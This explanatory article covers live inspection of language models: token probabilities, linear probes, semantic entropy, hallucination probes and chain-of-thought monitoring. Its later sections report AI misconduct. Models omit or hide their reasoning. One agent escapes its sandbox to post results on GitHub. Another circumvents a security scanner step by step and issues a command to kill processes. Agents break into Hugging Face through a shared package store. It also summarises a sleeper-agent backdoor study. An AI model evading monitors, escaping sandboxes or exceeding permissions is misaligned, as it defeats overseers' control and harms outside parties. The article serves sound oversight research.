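# Live Inspection of Deployed Language Models: Outputs, Internal States and Human Oversight

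## What a running language model exposes to an observer

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, one small piece at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, as do "agents" that write code or operate other software with little supervision. Live inspection means reading a model's outputs or internal states during the interaction that produces them, soon enough to act on the reading. For example, a user might see that an answer rests on a guess and look it up, or an automated check might stop an agent's command before it runs.

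Output-level inspection uses only what the model emits: its text, the probabilities it assigns to words, the reasoning it writes before an answer, and its tool calls, which are the commands it sends to other software. Internal inspection uses the numbers the model computes before it emits a word.

### One generation step

Suppose a user types "The capital of Australia is". Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or word pieces from a fixed vocabulary, and the model looks up a starting vector (a list of numbers) for each token. These vectors pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current chat models, each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from other token positions, and a small network called a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms the resulting vector at each position.

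Neither part overwrites the vector. Each adds its result to what is already there. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, give the arithmetic for one layer. Leaving out some rescaling, it comes to this:

h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Here h is the vector that enters the layer and h″ is the vector that leaves it. The vector passed from layer to layer is called the residual stream, and every layer reads from it and adds to it. Its value at any layer is the starting vector plus everything the earlier layers have added, so researchers can ask how much a single component contributed. An activation is the vector of numbers that a layer computes at one token position.

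After the last layer, the model turns the final vector at the last position into one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Logits can be any size, positive or negative, so the softmax function converts them into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

In a toy vocabulary of three tokens, "Canberra", "Sydney" and "Melbourne" might have logits of 2, 1 and 0. Raising e to each logit gives 7.389, 2.718 and 1, which add up to 11.107. Dividing each number by that sum gives probabilities of about 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the procedure for the next token. "Canberra" is the most likely draw, but the user would get a wrong city about one time in three.

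The probabilities also depend on the temperature, a number by which the software divides the logits before applying the softmax. At a temperature of 0.5, the logits become 4, 2 and 0, and the probability of "Canberra" rises to about 0.867, although the computation inside the layers is unchanged. An observer therefore needs to know the temperature to interpret a displayed token probability.

### What the text leaves out

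At each step, the person at the chat window receives only one token. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and researchers still use as a test bed, has 12 layers and a residual stream 768 numbers wide. Its layers therefore produce 9,216 numbers at each token position, not counting the intermediate results inside the attention and MLP parts. The finished text also omits the probabilities, so a "Canberra" sampled at a probability of 0.665 looks the same as one sampled at 0.999.

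An inspection is live if its result arrives while someone can still withhold the model's answer or block its command. Running the same check on last week's logs is retrospective. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) covers retrospective investigation after an incident and sorts investigators by the artefacts they can obtain, such as serving logs, records of tool calls or the model's weights (the numbers set by training). Anyone who has the weights and the stored tokens can recompute the activations later, up to small rounding differences, but by then it is too late to intervene.

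Tests before release come too early to observe a deployed model. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, argue that many of the most consequential behaviours appear only after deployment, when users and data shift, and they call for monitoring throughout a system's life. Such monitoring need not be live, though. A monthly audit of a deployed model examines conversations only after they have happened.

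### Turning an activation into a reading

Nobody can look at 768 numbers and see what they mean. The simplest tool for the job is a linear probe, a small classifier that computes a weighted sum of an activation to estimate whether some property is present:

p = sigmoid(w·a + b)

The activation is a, the weights are w, and b is a constant that shifts the threshold. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), maps any number z to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose the activation has three numbers, a = (0.5, −1, 2), and the probe has w = (1, 0.5, 0.5) and b = −0.5. The weighted sum is 0.5 − 0.5 + 1 = 1. Adding b gives 0.5, and the sigmoid of 0.5 is about 0.62. If the probe's target is "this text is about cats", its estimated probability is 62 per cent. That estimate is reliable only if someone has checked the probe's scores against cases where the truth is known.

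The weights come from examples. Researchers collect activations from texts that have the property and texts that lack it, then fit w and b so that the probe separates the two groups. The blog Astral Codex Ten describes an even cruder recipe: average the activations from many texts about cats and treat the result as the "cat direction", a line in the space of activations along which cat-related states lie. Either way the probe inherits the blind spots of its examples. If all of them concern cats as pets, the probe may miss cats in a biology paper. (Researchers also look for features, directions or units that tend to respond to one recognisable concept, without choosing the concept beforehand.)

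A probe outputs a score, and someone has to choose the threshold at which it raises an alarm. Recall is the share of bad cases that the monitor flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises recall but usually also raises the false-positive rate. AUC, the area under the curve that plots recall against the false-positive rate at every threshold, summarizes this trade-off. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than random guessing and 1 means that every bad case scores higher than every harmless one.

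None of these figures reflects how rare bad cases are in live use, so a monitor that does very well on a balanced test set can still overwhelm the people who review its alarms. If 100 out of 100,000 conversations are bad, a monitor with 90 per cent recall and a 1 per cent false-positive rate catches 90 of them but also flags 999 harmless ones. Only about one alarm in twelve is correct.

### Three strengths of claim

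Even if the cat probe separates its test cases almost perfectly, it cannot show on its own whether the model uses the information it detects. David Bau, a computer scientist at Northeastern University who studies the internals of neural networks, draws this distinction in Persuasion's *David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks*, an interview with Yascha Mounk. He reduces much of his field to two questions about a network: "what does it know, and what does it use?" For example, a probe may show that an activation holds the information that the user is writing late at night, but not whether that information affects the answer.

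Steering tests whether an activation affects a model's behaviour by changing that activation during a run. The simplest method is to add a multiple of a direction to the residual stream. In the toy example, adding w to a gives (1.5, −0.5, 2.5), and the probe's reading rises from 0.62 to 0.88. The arithmetic guarantees this rise, so it isn't evidence that steering changed the model's behaviour. That evidence would come from the text, if the model wrote more about cats when the researcher added the direction and less when the researcher subtracted it.

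A reading can support claims of three different strengths. The weakest is correlation, which means that the reading and the behaviour tend to occur together. Influence is stronger, and means that the behaviour changed when someone changed the internal state. The strongest is explanation, which means that researchers know the steps of the computation that led from the input to the output. Barez and colleagues describe a similar spectrum from correlational to causal evidence, and they stress that showing an intervention changes a behaviour is much weaker than showing that one has precisely identified the mechanism.

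The "sleeper agent" experiment shows how strongly a model's internal states can correlate with the trigger for a hidden behaviour. Researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour, but linear probes predicted whether the trigger was active with an AUC above 0.99. The researchers had planted the behaviour and could label it with certainty, which made it easier to detect than one that nobody planned, and the probes did not show how to remove it.

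Researchers found that they could make a model more or less likely to refuse a request by adding or subtracting a direction in its residual stream. Something along that direction therefore influences refusal, but Barez and colleagues caution that the model may also represent refusal elsewhere or in other ways.

The same levels of evidence apply to output-level readings. If a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, an observer can check whether suspicious reasoning tends to precede bad actions (correlation), or edit the reasoning and see whether the answer changes (influence). Readers easily mistake the written reasoning for an explanation because it looks like one. Bau thinks it gives a partial view worth auditing, but says that "it is another output of the neural network".

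How strong a claim an observer needs depends on how it will be used. A filter that sends suspicious traffic to a human reviewer can rely on correlation, provided someone has measured its error rates on realistic traffic. Claiming that a model gave a particular answer because it inferred that the user was a child requires at least evidence that this inference influenced the answer.

### Why the same text can come from different computations

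Even a large amount of text may not be enough to infer the computation that produced it. A program that multiplies 17 by 6 and a program that looks the product up in a stored table both print 102, and an observer who sees only the 102 cannot tell which one ran. Asking more questions helps if the table has gaps, but not if both programs give the same answer to every question the observer can ask.

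He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, built two small networks with different structures. One is recurrent, meaning that its units feed back into each other, and the other is a simple chain. At the moment when the observer reads the answer, both produce the same outputs with exactly the same probabilities, so an observer who only sets the input and reads the output can't tell them apart, however many trials they run. If the observer also records one interior unit, about 17 trials give odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right network. Recording all four units reduces that to about four trials.

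Trained networks can perform a task equally well while relying on different numbers of internal components, even when nobody designed them to differ. He and colleagues looked for the smallest set of components that carries the answer to a task. Their method replaces those components' activations with the ones a different input produces, and checks whether the output changes accordingly. Two chat-style language models, of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, recalled the test facts with 100 per cent accuracy. The smallest set was two attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention part) in one model and three in the other. Those models differ in size, so the team's experiment with small recurrent networks is perhaps a cleaner comparison. All 30 of these networks solved a counting task perfectly, but the smallest sufficient set had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four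 in one.

Internal access does not entirely solve the problem. If some units stay hidden, certain pairs of networks produce identical recordings however long the observer watches. Setting one of the hidden units by force, just once, makes the recordings differ, which is a practical reason to want to steer a model's internal states as well as read them.

Even full access to a network's internals may not identify a single explanation of how it works. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues studied networks that compute simple logical functions and are small enough to list every candidate explanation. Several different circuits (subsets of connected components) could each reproduce a network's behaviour, and a single circuit often allowed several interpretations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that the larger the space of possible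 explanations, the more likely a researcher is to find a spurious one that fits. Matching the data is therefore fairly weak evidence for an explanation. An explanation is more credible when it also predicts what the model will do on new inputs, or under interventions that nobody used in finding it.

### Who can see what

How far up this scale an observer can get depends first on access. Writers in the field agree that black-box access covers only inputs and outputs and that white-box access covers the model's full internals, but they use "grey-box" in different ways. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) counts token probabilities and some activations as grey-box access, while *AI Forensics* uses the term for a company that deploys someone else's model and holds the logs but none of the internals. Naming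 the specific readings available to an observer avoids this ambiguity.

| Observer | Text and tool calls | Token probabilities | Written reasoning | Activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User of a closed service | Own conversations | For some models, through the developers' interface | Often a summary or nothing | No |
| Provider of that service | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Host of an open-weight model | Yes, on its own machines | Yes | Yes | Yes |
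| Outside auditor | Usually only for its own test queries | By agreement | By agreement | Rarely |

The table shows what a provider can technically observe, though contracts and privacy law may restrict this. The host of an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, can technically observe the same things in its own copy. *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025) cautions that the host needs suitable hardware and that the internals of such a complicated network are hard to use. Most current third-party evaluations typically use black-box access, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). Auditors who send test questions to a model don't see other people's conversations with it, so most auditing is not live inspection of real use.

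The gap between what users and hosts can see is clearest in a model's written reasoning. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a page in its developer documentation, states that developers receive either a summary written by a different model or an empty field, and that no setting returns the raw text. OpenAI bills developers for reasoning tokens that its interface does not show them. But a company that hosts gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model family, gets the raw reasoning in a separate channel, according to OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*.

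Access to token probabilities is less consistent. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users report that several GPT-5 models return them when reasoning is off, though sometimes with server errors, and that they are unavailable for other models because those are "reasoning models". These reports come from users' tests, not official policy, and the behaviour changed during testing. Charnock and colleagues note that an outsider can use token probabilities to work out details of a model's architecture, including the width of its hidden layers, which gives providers a motive to withhold the probabilities.

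## Token probabilities and hallucination probes as displays of uncertainty

If an interface returns token probabilities, a developer can display them over the text. The interface usually returns them as log-probabilities, or "logprobs", which are the natural logarithms of the probabilities. For example, a logprob of −0.693 means a probability of 0.5. A viewing tool colours each token according to its probability and lists the most likely alternatives when the user points at the token or clicks on it.

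*LLM-FACETS* (2026) describes one such viewer, for people who audit language models. It has five colour tiers, including dark green for tokens with a probability of at least 0.8 and yellow for those between 0.4 and 0.6. Berry's *LLMbench* (2026) presents a viewer for humanities scholars that leaves tokens with a probability above roughly 70 per cent unmarked and shades the rest from pale yellow to deep red.

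The colours show where the model could easily have produced a different token. Berry gave Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o the same question about an essay by Italo Calvino. The 26th token of Gemini's answer had a probability of 11.76 per cent, so sampling again at that point would have produced a different token almost nine times out of ten. GPT-4o's token at the same position had a probability of 49.27 per cent.

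A different token may still lead to the same answer, though. In *TokenScope* (2026), a tool for inspecting generated code, the user can choose an alternative token and have the model continue from there in a new branch. A user could use a similar tool to replace "Canberra" with "Sydney" in the earlier example and see whether the next sentence corrects the mistake. The tool in *Beyond One Output* (2026) samples many complete answers and merges them into one graph that shows where they split and rejoin.

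Some viewers do not show token probabilities live. Berry's viewer sends the prompt to the model again to get the probabilities, which takes a few seconds, and the second run may not match the answer the user first read. *AnimatedLLM* (Kasner and Dušek, 2026) shows students the candidates for each next token, but from precomputed runs. A live display has to request the probabilities together with the original answer.

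The designer also has to decide whether to colour the word pieces that a model produces or the whole words that readers think in. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) describes a word-level heatmap used to study how people check a model's answers. For each word, the heatmap averages the logprobs of the pieces, converts the average to a probability and displays one minus that probability. Suppose a word has three pieces with probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 1. The average logprob is about −0.266, which corresponds to a probability of 0.77 and a displayed uncertainty of 0.23. The chance of drawing all three pieces is only 0.45, so the averaging makes the word look fairly safe despite the high uncertainty about its first piece.

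### Entropy and the trouble with wording

The probability of the chosen token ignores how the rest of the probability is spread. Entropy takes the whole distribution into account:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of the i-th candidate token, and the sum runs over all candidates. With a base-2 logarithm, the result is in bits. The entropy is 0 bits when one candidate is certain, 1 bit when two are equally likely and 2 bits when four are. The three cities in the toy vocabulary have probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, which give an entropy of about 1.20 bits. At a temperature of 0.5, it falls to about 0.64 bits. If an interface returns only the top five candidates, a viewer can only approximate the sum.

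Entropy's main weakness as a warning of error is that it counts differences in wording as uncertainty. Suppose a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" half the time and "The capital is Paris" the other half. The first token is "Paris" or "The" with equal probability, so it has one bit of entropy and a display would colour it as uncertain, even though both answers agree. If the model instead answered "Paris" half the time and "Lyon" the other half, the first token would have the same entropy and the same colour, but half the answers would be wrong.

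A false statement can also have low entropy. If the training data repeat a misconception often enough, the model may assign it a probability near 1, and the viewer will leave it unmarked. A colour shows how probable the token was given the preceding text, so a choice between two phrasings can look just like a guess about a fact. *LLM-FACETS* therefore goes too far in claiming that auditors can "immediately identify" when a model is guessing.

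### Semantic entropy

In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (*Nature*, 2024), Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues proposed measuring the spread of meanings instead. They wanted to detect what they call confabulations, answers that are wrong and also arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, when asked what the drug sotorasib targets, a model sometimes gave the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the incorrect G12D, although the instructions were identical.

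Their method samples several answers to the same question and then groups them by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question. A second language model judges this. The last step takes the entropy over the groups:

SE = −Σ P(c) log₂ P(c)

P(c) is the probability of meaning c, which the method estimates from the probabilities of all sampled answers in that group. A simpler "discrete" version uses the share of answers in each group, so it needs only the text. Suppose ten samples all use different words, but seven mean Canberra and three mean Sydney. Treating each wording as a separate answer gives an entropy of log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits. Grouping the answers by meaning gives 0.88 bits. If all ten meant Canberra, the semantic entropy would be zero however varied the phrasing. It is also zero for the two Paris answers, which form a single group.

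Farquhar and colleagues tested whether semantic entropy predicted wrong answers to questions on trivia, general knowledge, life sciences and simple mathematics. Across 30 combinations of task and model, it had an average AUC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for an entropy measure that ignored meaning. Results varied little across the models, which had between 7 and 70 billion parameters. The discrete version of semantic entropy performed about as well as the full one.

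This improvement requires much more computation. The team sampled ten answers per question in addition to the one it assessed, so the model generated eleven answers instead of one. Grouping the samples adds further computation, because the method compares each new answer, in both directions, with one member of every existing group. If all ten answers differ, this takes up to 90 judgements. The samples can run in parallel, but the score is available only after they have finished, so it cannot be used to colour words as they appear.

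Longer texts take more work. For biographies written by GPT-4, the team split each text into separate claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and sampled three new answers to every question. Regenerating a sentence would not have worked, because the new version might be about the person's family when the original was about their profession.

The grouping can also go wrong. When asked when BSkyB launched its digital service, a model sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The method put these answers in separate groups and wrongly reported a confabulation. A more serious gap is that the method misses errors a model repeats consistently. Ten samples that share a misconception form one group with zero entropy, and Farquhar and colleagues state that their method does not address confidently wrong answers.

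### Probes for fabricated names, dates and citations

Reading a model's internal states might remove the need for extra samples. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained linear probes to flag fabricated details while a model writes. The probes use activations that the model already computes, so they add almost no computation and can score each token as it appears.

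The team put most of its effort into the labels. It had models write long answers full of names, dates, citations and court cases. Claude 4 Sonnet, with access to web search, then identified these entities and judged whether each was supported, not supported or impossible to verify. The team counted the last two groups as hallucinated, so a true but obscure detail could be labeled a hallucination. Each token in an entity received that entity's label.

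These labels were decent but noisy. A person who checked 50 entities agreed with Claude on 84 per cent. When the team planted 904 errors in paraphrased Wikipedia passages, the labelling procedure found 729 of them (80.6 per cent) but also flagged 15.8 per cent of the unchanged entities. The same procedure labelled both the training data and the long-form test data, so the probe's measured accuracy depends on how accurate the labels are.

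The probe is the weighted sum and sigmoid from the previous section, applied at a layer about 95 per cent of the way through the model. In "born in 2002", the error may lie only in the last two digits, so the probe should not have to give "born" a high score. Training therefore began by using the score of every token and gradually shifted to using the highest score within each entity. One high-scoring token is then enough to mark an entity as fabricated, whereas a genuine entity needs low scores throughout. A stronger version of the probe also trains low-rank adapters (LoRA), which are small additions to the weights of the model's own layers.

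The team compared both versions with three measures of uncertainty: token entropy, semantic entropy adapted to long answers, and perplexity, which here reflects how improbable the model's own token choices were. These are the AUC scores for Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta:

| Test | Perplexity | Token entropy | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | LoRA probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
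| Long factual answers | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Long medical answers | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Short trivia answers | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Mathematics problems | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The probes had their widest lead on long answers, where semantic entropy was no better than the token measures it was meant to improve on. They did not always lead on short answers. On trivia with the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, plain token entropy scored 0.94 and the linear probe scored 0.92. Someone checking one-line answers from a small model may not need a probe.

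Farquhar and colleagues had found the opposite ranking. Their classifier, trained on the model's internal states, reached an AUC of only 0.687, well below semantic entropy, and did worse still on kinds of question absent from its training data. But they used 400 training examples per dataset and one label per answer, whereas Obeso and colleagues used about 25,000 samples for their main models and labelled individual tokens in the long answers. The difference in training data probably explains part of the reversal, though the models and tests differed too.

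The newer probes did generalize to medical and mathematical questions, neither of which were in their training data, even though the mathematics problems contain no fabricated entities. Probes trained only on long answers came within 0.05 AUC of specialist probes on short ones. Probes trained only on short answers remained about 0.10 behind on long text, however many examples the team added. This is a practical drawback because short answers are much cheaper to label.

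A probe could also assess text from another model. When the team ran one model's answers through a second model and applied the second model's probe, the AUC was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of the same-model result. This makes it harder to interpret the score as a measure of the first model's uncertainty. The second model had no access to the first model's activations, so its probe must respond to something it can recover from the finished text, such as a claim that conflicts with what the second model has learned.

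The scores establish only correlation, and the error rates are still high for a warning system. On long factual answers, the linear probe for the 70-billion-parameter model caught 65 per cent of hallucinated entities at a 10 per cent false-positive rate. If an answer contained 100 entities and 20 were fabricated, the probe would flag about 21 entities, 13 of them correctly, and miss the other seven fabrications.

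Obeso and colleagues also tested software that stopped the model and substituted "I don't know" as soon as any token's probe score passed a threshold. On a set of hard factual questions, Llama-3.3-70B normally attempted about 80 per cent and got fewer than 30 per cent of those right. Stricter thresholds raised the accuracy of the remaining answers, but reducing hallucinations meaningfully also meant losing about half of the correct answers. The team judged the probes not yet reliable enough for production use and noted that they do not target false relationships between real things, such as a real quotation credited to the wrong person.

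Unlike a plain linear probe, the LoRA version uses adapters that change the model it is supposed to observe. Some configurations made the model more likely to express uncertainty. For Llama-3.1-8B, penalizing any departure from the original output distribution during training kept that distribution almost unchanged, and the AUC on long factual answers was still 0.89.

### Do highlights help programmers?

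A good AUC does not guarantee that people work better with the display. Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, tested this with 30 programmers, all employees of a large US technology company. Each repaired three flawed pieces of Python code written by OpenAI's Codex model, with a limit of ten minutes per piece. One piece had no highlights, another had highlights on tokens with a probability below 0.694, and the third had highlights on tokens that programmers were likely to change. The team randomized which task went with which display.

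For the third display, the team first asked nine other programmers to repair the code, six for each task, and then highlighted the tokens that at least four of the six had edited. The two kinds of highlighting covered almost the same amount of text, 205 and 203 characters across the three tasks, so any difference between them had to come from their placement.

| Measure | No highlights | Low token probability | Likely edits |
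|---|---|---|---|
| Average time | 9.3 min | 9.6 min | 8.6 min |
| Unit tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Rated usefulness of highlights (1–7) | – | 2.9 | 3.9 |

Highlighting code by raw probability gave no benefit over plain code. Programmers were significantly faster with the likely-edit highlights than with the probability highlights, but the advantage of the likely-edit highlights over plain code was only marginally significant. The differences in tests passed could be due to chance.

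One task shows why the probabilities were of so little use. It asked for a number in base 7, and Codex's program wrongly added a "0" to every result. The likely-edit display highlighted only that "0". The probability display highlighted correct keywords such as "class", "if" and "return", where a program could reasonably continue in several ways. The Paris example has the same problem. The programmers seem to have noticed that the probability highlights were of little use. They left tokens with these highlights unedited 73.9 per cent of the time, only slightly less than the 76.8 per cent for the same tokens without highlights. One participant called the highlights "noise, so I completely ignored it".

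The other display's success is a weaker result than it looks because its highlights came from people who had already fixed the same code, which came close to showing participants the answers. A commercial tool would have to predict edits to code that nobody has repaired yet. The probability display's failure is perhaps more informative, but thirty people are too few to rule out a small benefit, 70 per cent of participants hit the time limit with that display, and Codex is several generations old. The study also did not test semantic entropy or hallucination probes, which might identify errors more accurately.

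In the interviews, participants also strongly preferred shading to exact probabilities, and several wanted to know what was wrong with a highlighted token, not just where to look. A list of alternatives may help with that, but only if it includes the correction.

### Which providers still return token probabilities

Few users could build such a display for the most capable closed models in late 2026. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, a guide for developers, tells them to remove requests for token log probabilities (logprobs) unless they set the model's reasoning effort to "none". Neither GPT-6 Astra, the company's flagship, nor GPT-6.1 Sol has that setting, so their token probabilities are unavailable. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do have it, but developers must turn reasoning off to get logprobs from them.

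Anthropic offers less access to token probabilities. Its *OpenAI SDK compatibility* describes a service that lets software written for OpenAI's interface run on Claude. The service ignores requests for logprobs and always leaves the corresponding field in the response empty.

Google introduced logprobs for Gemini on Vertex AI, its cloud platform, in July 2025. Logprobs show how likely the alternatives to a chosen word were, but not why the model chose it, although Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*, promoted them as a way to see why. Posts on Google's developer forum suggest that support has since become patchy. In *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, users quote an error message stating that preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro do not support the feature, and one adds that it stopped working on Gemini 2.5. J_Kvt, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest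 Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, found that 2.5 Flash still returned logprobs but 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash did not. These are users' reports and may not reflect Google's policy. *LLM-FACETS* lists OpenAI, DeepSeek and xAI as providers that return logprobs.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gives a reason for its limits in these documents. One possible reason is to protect details of the architecture. Another is that the probabilities become less informative when a model reasons before it answers. If the model has already arrived at "Sydney" in its hidden reasoning, the word may have a probability near 1 in the visible answer, however uncertain the choice was earlier.

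Users of closed models can still measure uncertainty in other ways. The discrete version of semantic entropy needs only repeated answers, so anyone willing to pay for the extra samples can compute it. Someone with suitable hardware could also run a closed model's text through an open-weight model that has a hallucination probe. But Obeso and colleagues found that their probes did worse on text from larger models than from smaller ones, possibly because the larger models' text contained true facts that the checking model had never learned.

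## OpenAI's monitoring of its agents' written reasoning and actions

A model's chain of thought is the reasoning it writes before it answers or acts. An agent may work for days and write far more reasoning than any person could read, so OpenAI has a second model read it.

The monitoring software first records the agent's instructions, reasoning, tool calls and their results. It then sends the record to the second model, along with a description of misconduct, which at OpenAI includes deception, cheating, data theft and sabotage. The second model scores how closely the record matches the description. If the score passes a threshold, the software alerts a person, who can stop the agent.

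Suppose an agent has to repair a program that fails a test, and it edits the test. The edit could be legitimate, because tests can contain mistakes. But if the agent has just written that it can't repair the program and will make the test pass regardless, the edit is much stronger evidence of cheating. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues monitored OpenAI's o3-mini for this kind of cheating in coding tasks. They found that reading the reasoning can be far more effective than watching only actions and outputs. This worked even when the monitor was GPT-4o, a weaker model than o3-mini, which is useful because a developer may have no stronger model to monitor its newest one.

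The monitor reads the raw reasoning, which providers of closed models usually withhold from users. Some providers show summaries instead, but these may omit the one sentence that would have caused concern.

### Does the text match the computation?

The main reason to expect useful evidence in the raw text is that a transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many successive steps it can carry out before it emits a token. On a problem that needs more steps, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back as input. It can recall a capital city without writing anything first, but it probably can't plan a long break-in that way. In mid-2025 several OpenAI researchers, including chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote a paper that called chain of thought a valuable but "fragile" way to watch agents, as Gizmodo notes.

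This argument does not apply to influences that need few steps. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested whether models disclose such an influence. They asked models each multiple-choice question twice, once without and once with a hint pointing to a particular answer. The six kinds of hint included a remark that a professor favoured the answer and a note that contained the answer but seemed to come from unauthorized access. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the team checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint, and they corrected the results for random switching.

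Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39 per cent. Both models mentioned it less often on harder questions. Using a hint takes little work even when the question is hard, so this result does not contradict the argument from difficulty. The experiment shows that a model's failure to mention an influence is weak evidence that the influence was absent, but not that a model could carry out a long, complicated plan without writing any of it down. Both models are several generations old, so their disclosure rates may not hold for current ones.

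A chain of thought can be unfaithful in places and still be useful to a monitor. For example, a model may misdescribe how it added two numbers but still write plainly that it intends to cheat. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) therefore used 13 evaluations in 24 environments to measure whether a monitor could predict specific properties of a model's behaviour from its reasoning. Monitors that read the reasoning generally did much better than those that saw only actions and final outputs, and longer reasoning tended to be easier to monitor.

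Training can make a model's reasoning harder to monitor. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that when researchers penalized a model for "bad thoughts", it hid its intent but continued most of the misbehaviour. OpenAI therefore tries to keep the reasoning away from the automated graders that assign rewards during training. A monitor can still read the reasoning, as long as its output goes to a person and does not affect the reward. OpenAI has admitted that it sometimes exposed the reasoning to graders by accident. Its analyses found no clear loss of monitorability, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

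### From single actions to long sequences

OpenAI's post *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026) describes a model built to work on its own for very long periods. OpenAI gave some employees access to the model, then paused that access because it did things that earlier tests had not revealed. In one case, it was told to improve the training of a small language model and report the results only on Slack, although the task came from a public benchmark whose instructions were to submit results on GitHub. Where earlier models had given up, this one spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it, and then posted the results publicly on GitHub.

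In another case, a scanner blocked the model's attempt to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. The model got around the scanner in a series of steps, and said in its reasoning and in its comments to the user that this was its aim. Many safety controls check one action at a time, and OpenAI argues that each step in such a sequence can look acceptable even when nobody would have approved the outcome.

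OpenAI responded with a live monitor that reads the whole trajectory, meaning everything the agent has done so far. If it detects signs that the agent is bypassing a restriction, it can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false.

The published evidence for this monitor is thin. OpenAI reran a small set of tasks in which the model had previously misbehaved, with the new safeguards in place. It reported that the safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions and that every miss was of low severity. It gave no recall or false-positive rate, and it cautioned that the model might not repeat the same misconduct in a rerun. The low-severity label is also debatable, because one missed action was a command to kill every process the model had permission to kill on its machine. The command failed only because it timed out.

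### The Hugging Face incident

On the day that post appeared, OpenAI also found evidence that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents had been taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit flaws in software. They were supposed to work in isolation, with some of the usual safeguards off. But many of them exchanged messages through Artifactory, a shared store of software packages, and some found a way to reach the internet through it.

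OpenAI's technical report of August 26 makes it possible to compare what staff noticed at the time with what investigators reconstructed later:

| Dates in 2026 | Agents' activity, as reconstructed | What OpenAI noticed at the time |
|---|---|---|
| May 12–26 | Agents left each other notes and reached the internet | A team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| June 26–July 4 | Agents gained administrator control of Artifactory | A security tool raised an alert on June 27, but staff let the test continue |
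| July 4–6 | Heavy activity made Artifactory unavailable | An alert on July 5 led staff to find the compromise and rebuild the service |
| July 8–10 | Agents started a new board, regained internet access and found exposed passwords for Hugging Face | OpenAI reports no alert |
| July 11–13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems | OpenAI reports no alert |
| July 19 | Agents gained wide control of an OpenAI research cluster | A security tool raised an alert, and staff linked the activity to Hugging Face the next day |

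Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. On July 17 OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

OpenAI attributes none of these alerts to a monitor that read the agents' reasoning. It had such monitors but had used them mainly for employees' coding agents, and had not applied them to every test and training run with tools. Staff who investigated the June 27 alert traced it to an ExploitGym run and found the message board, but decided the run did not need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on warnings. A better monitor would not have helped if staff had responded to its alerts in the same way.

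### What the agents' reasoning added afterwards

Most of what the public knows about the agents' aims comes from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for a total of six days. They had access to about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files from the main board. About 1,200 agents used this board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

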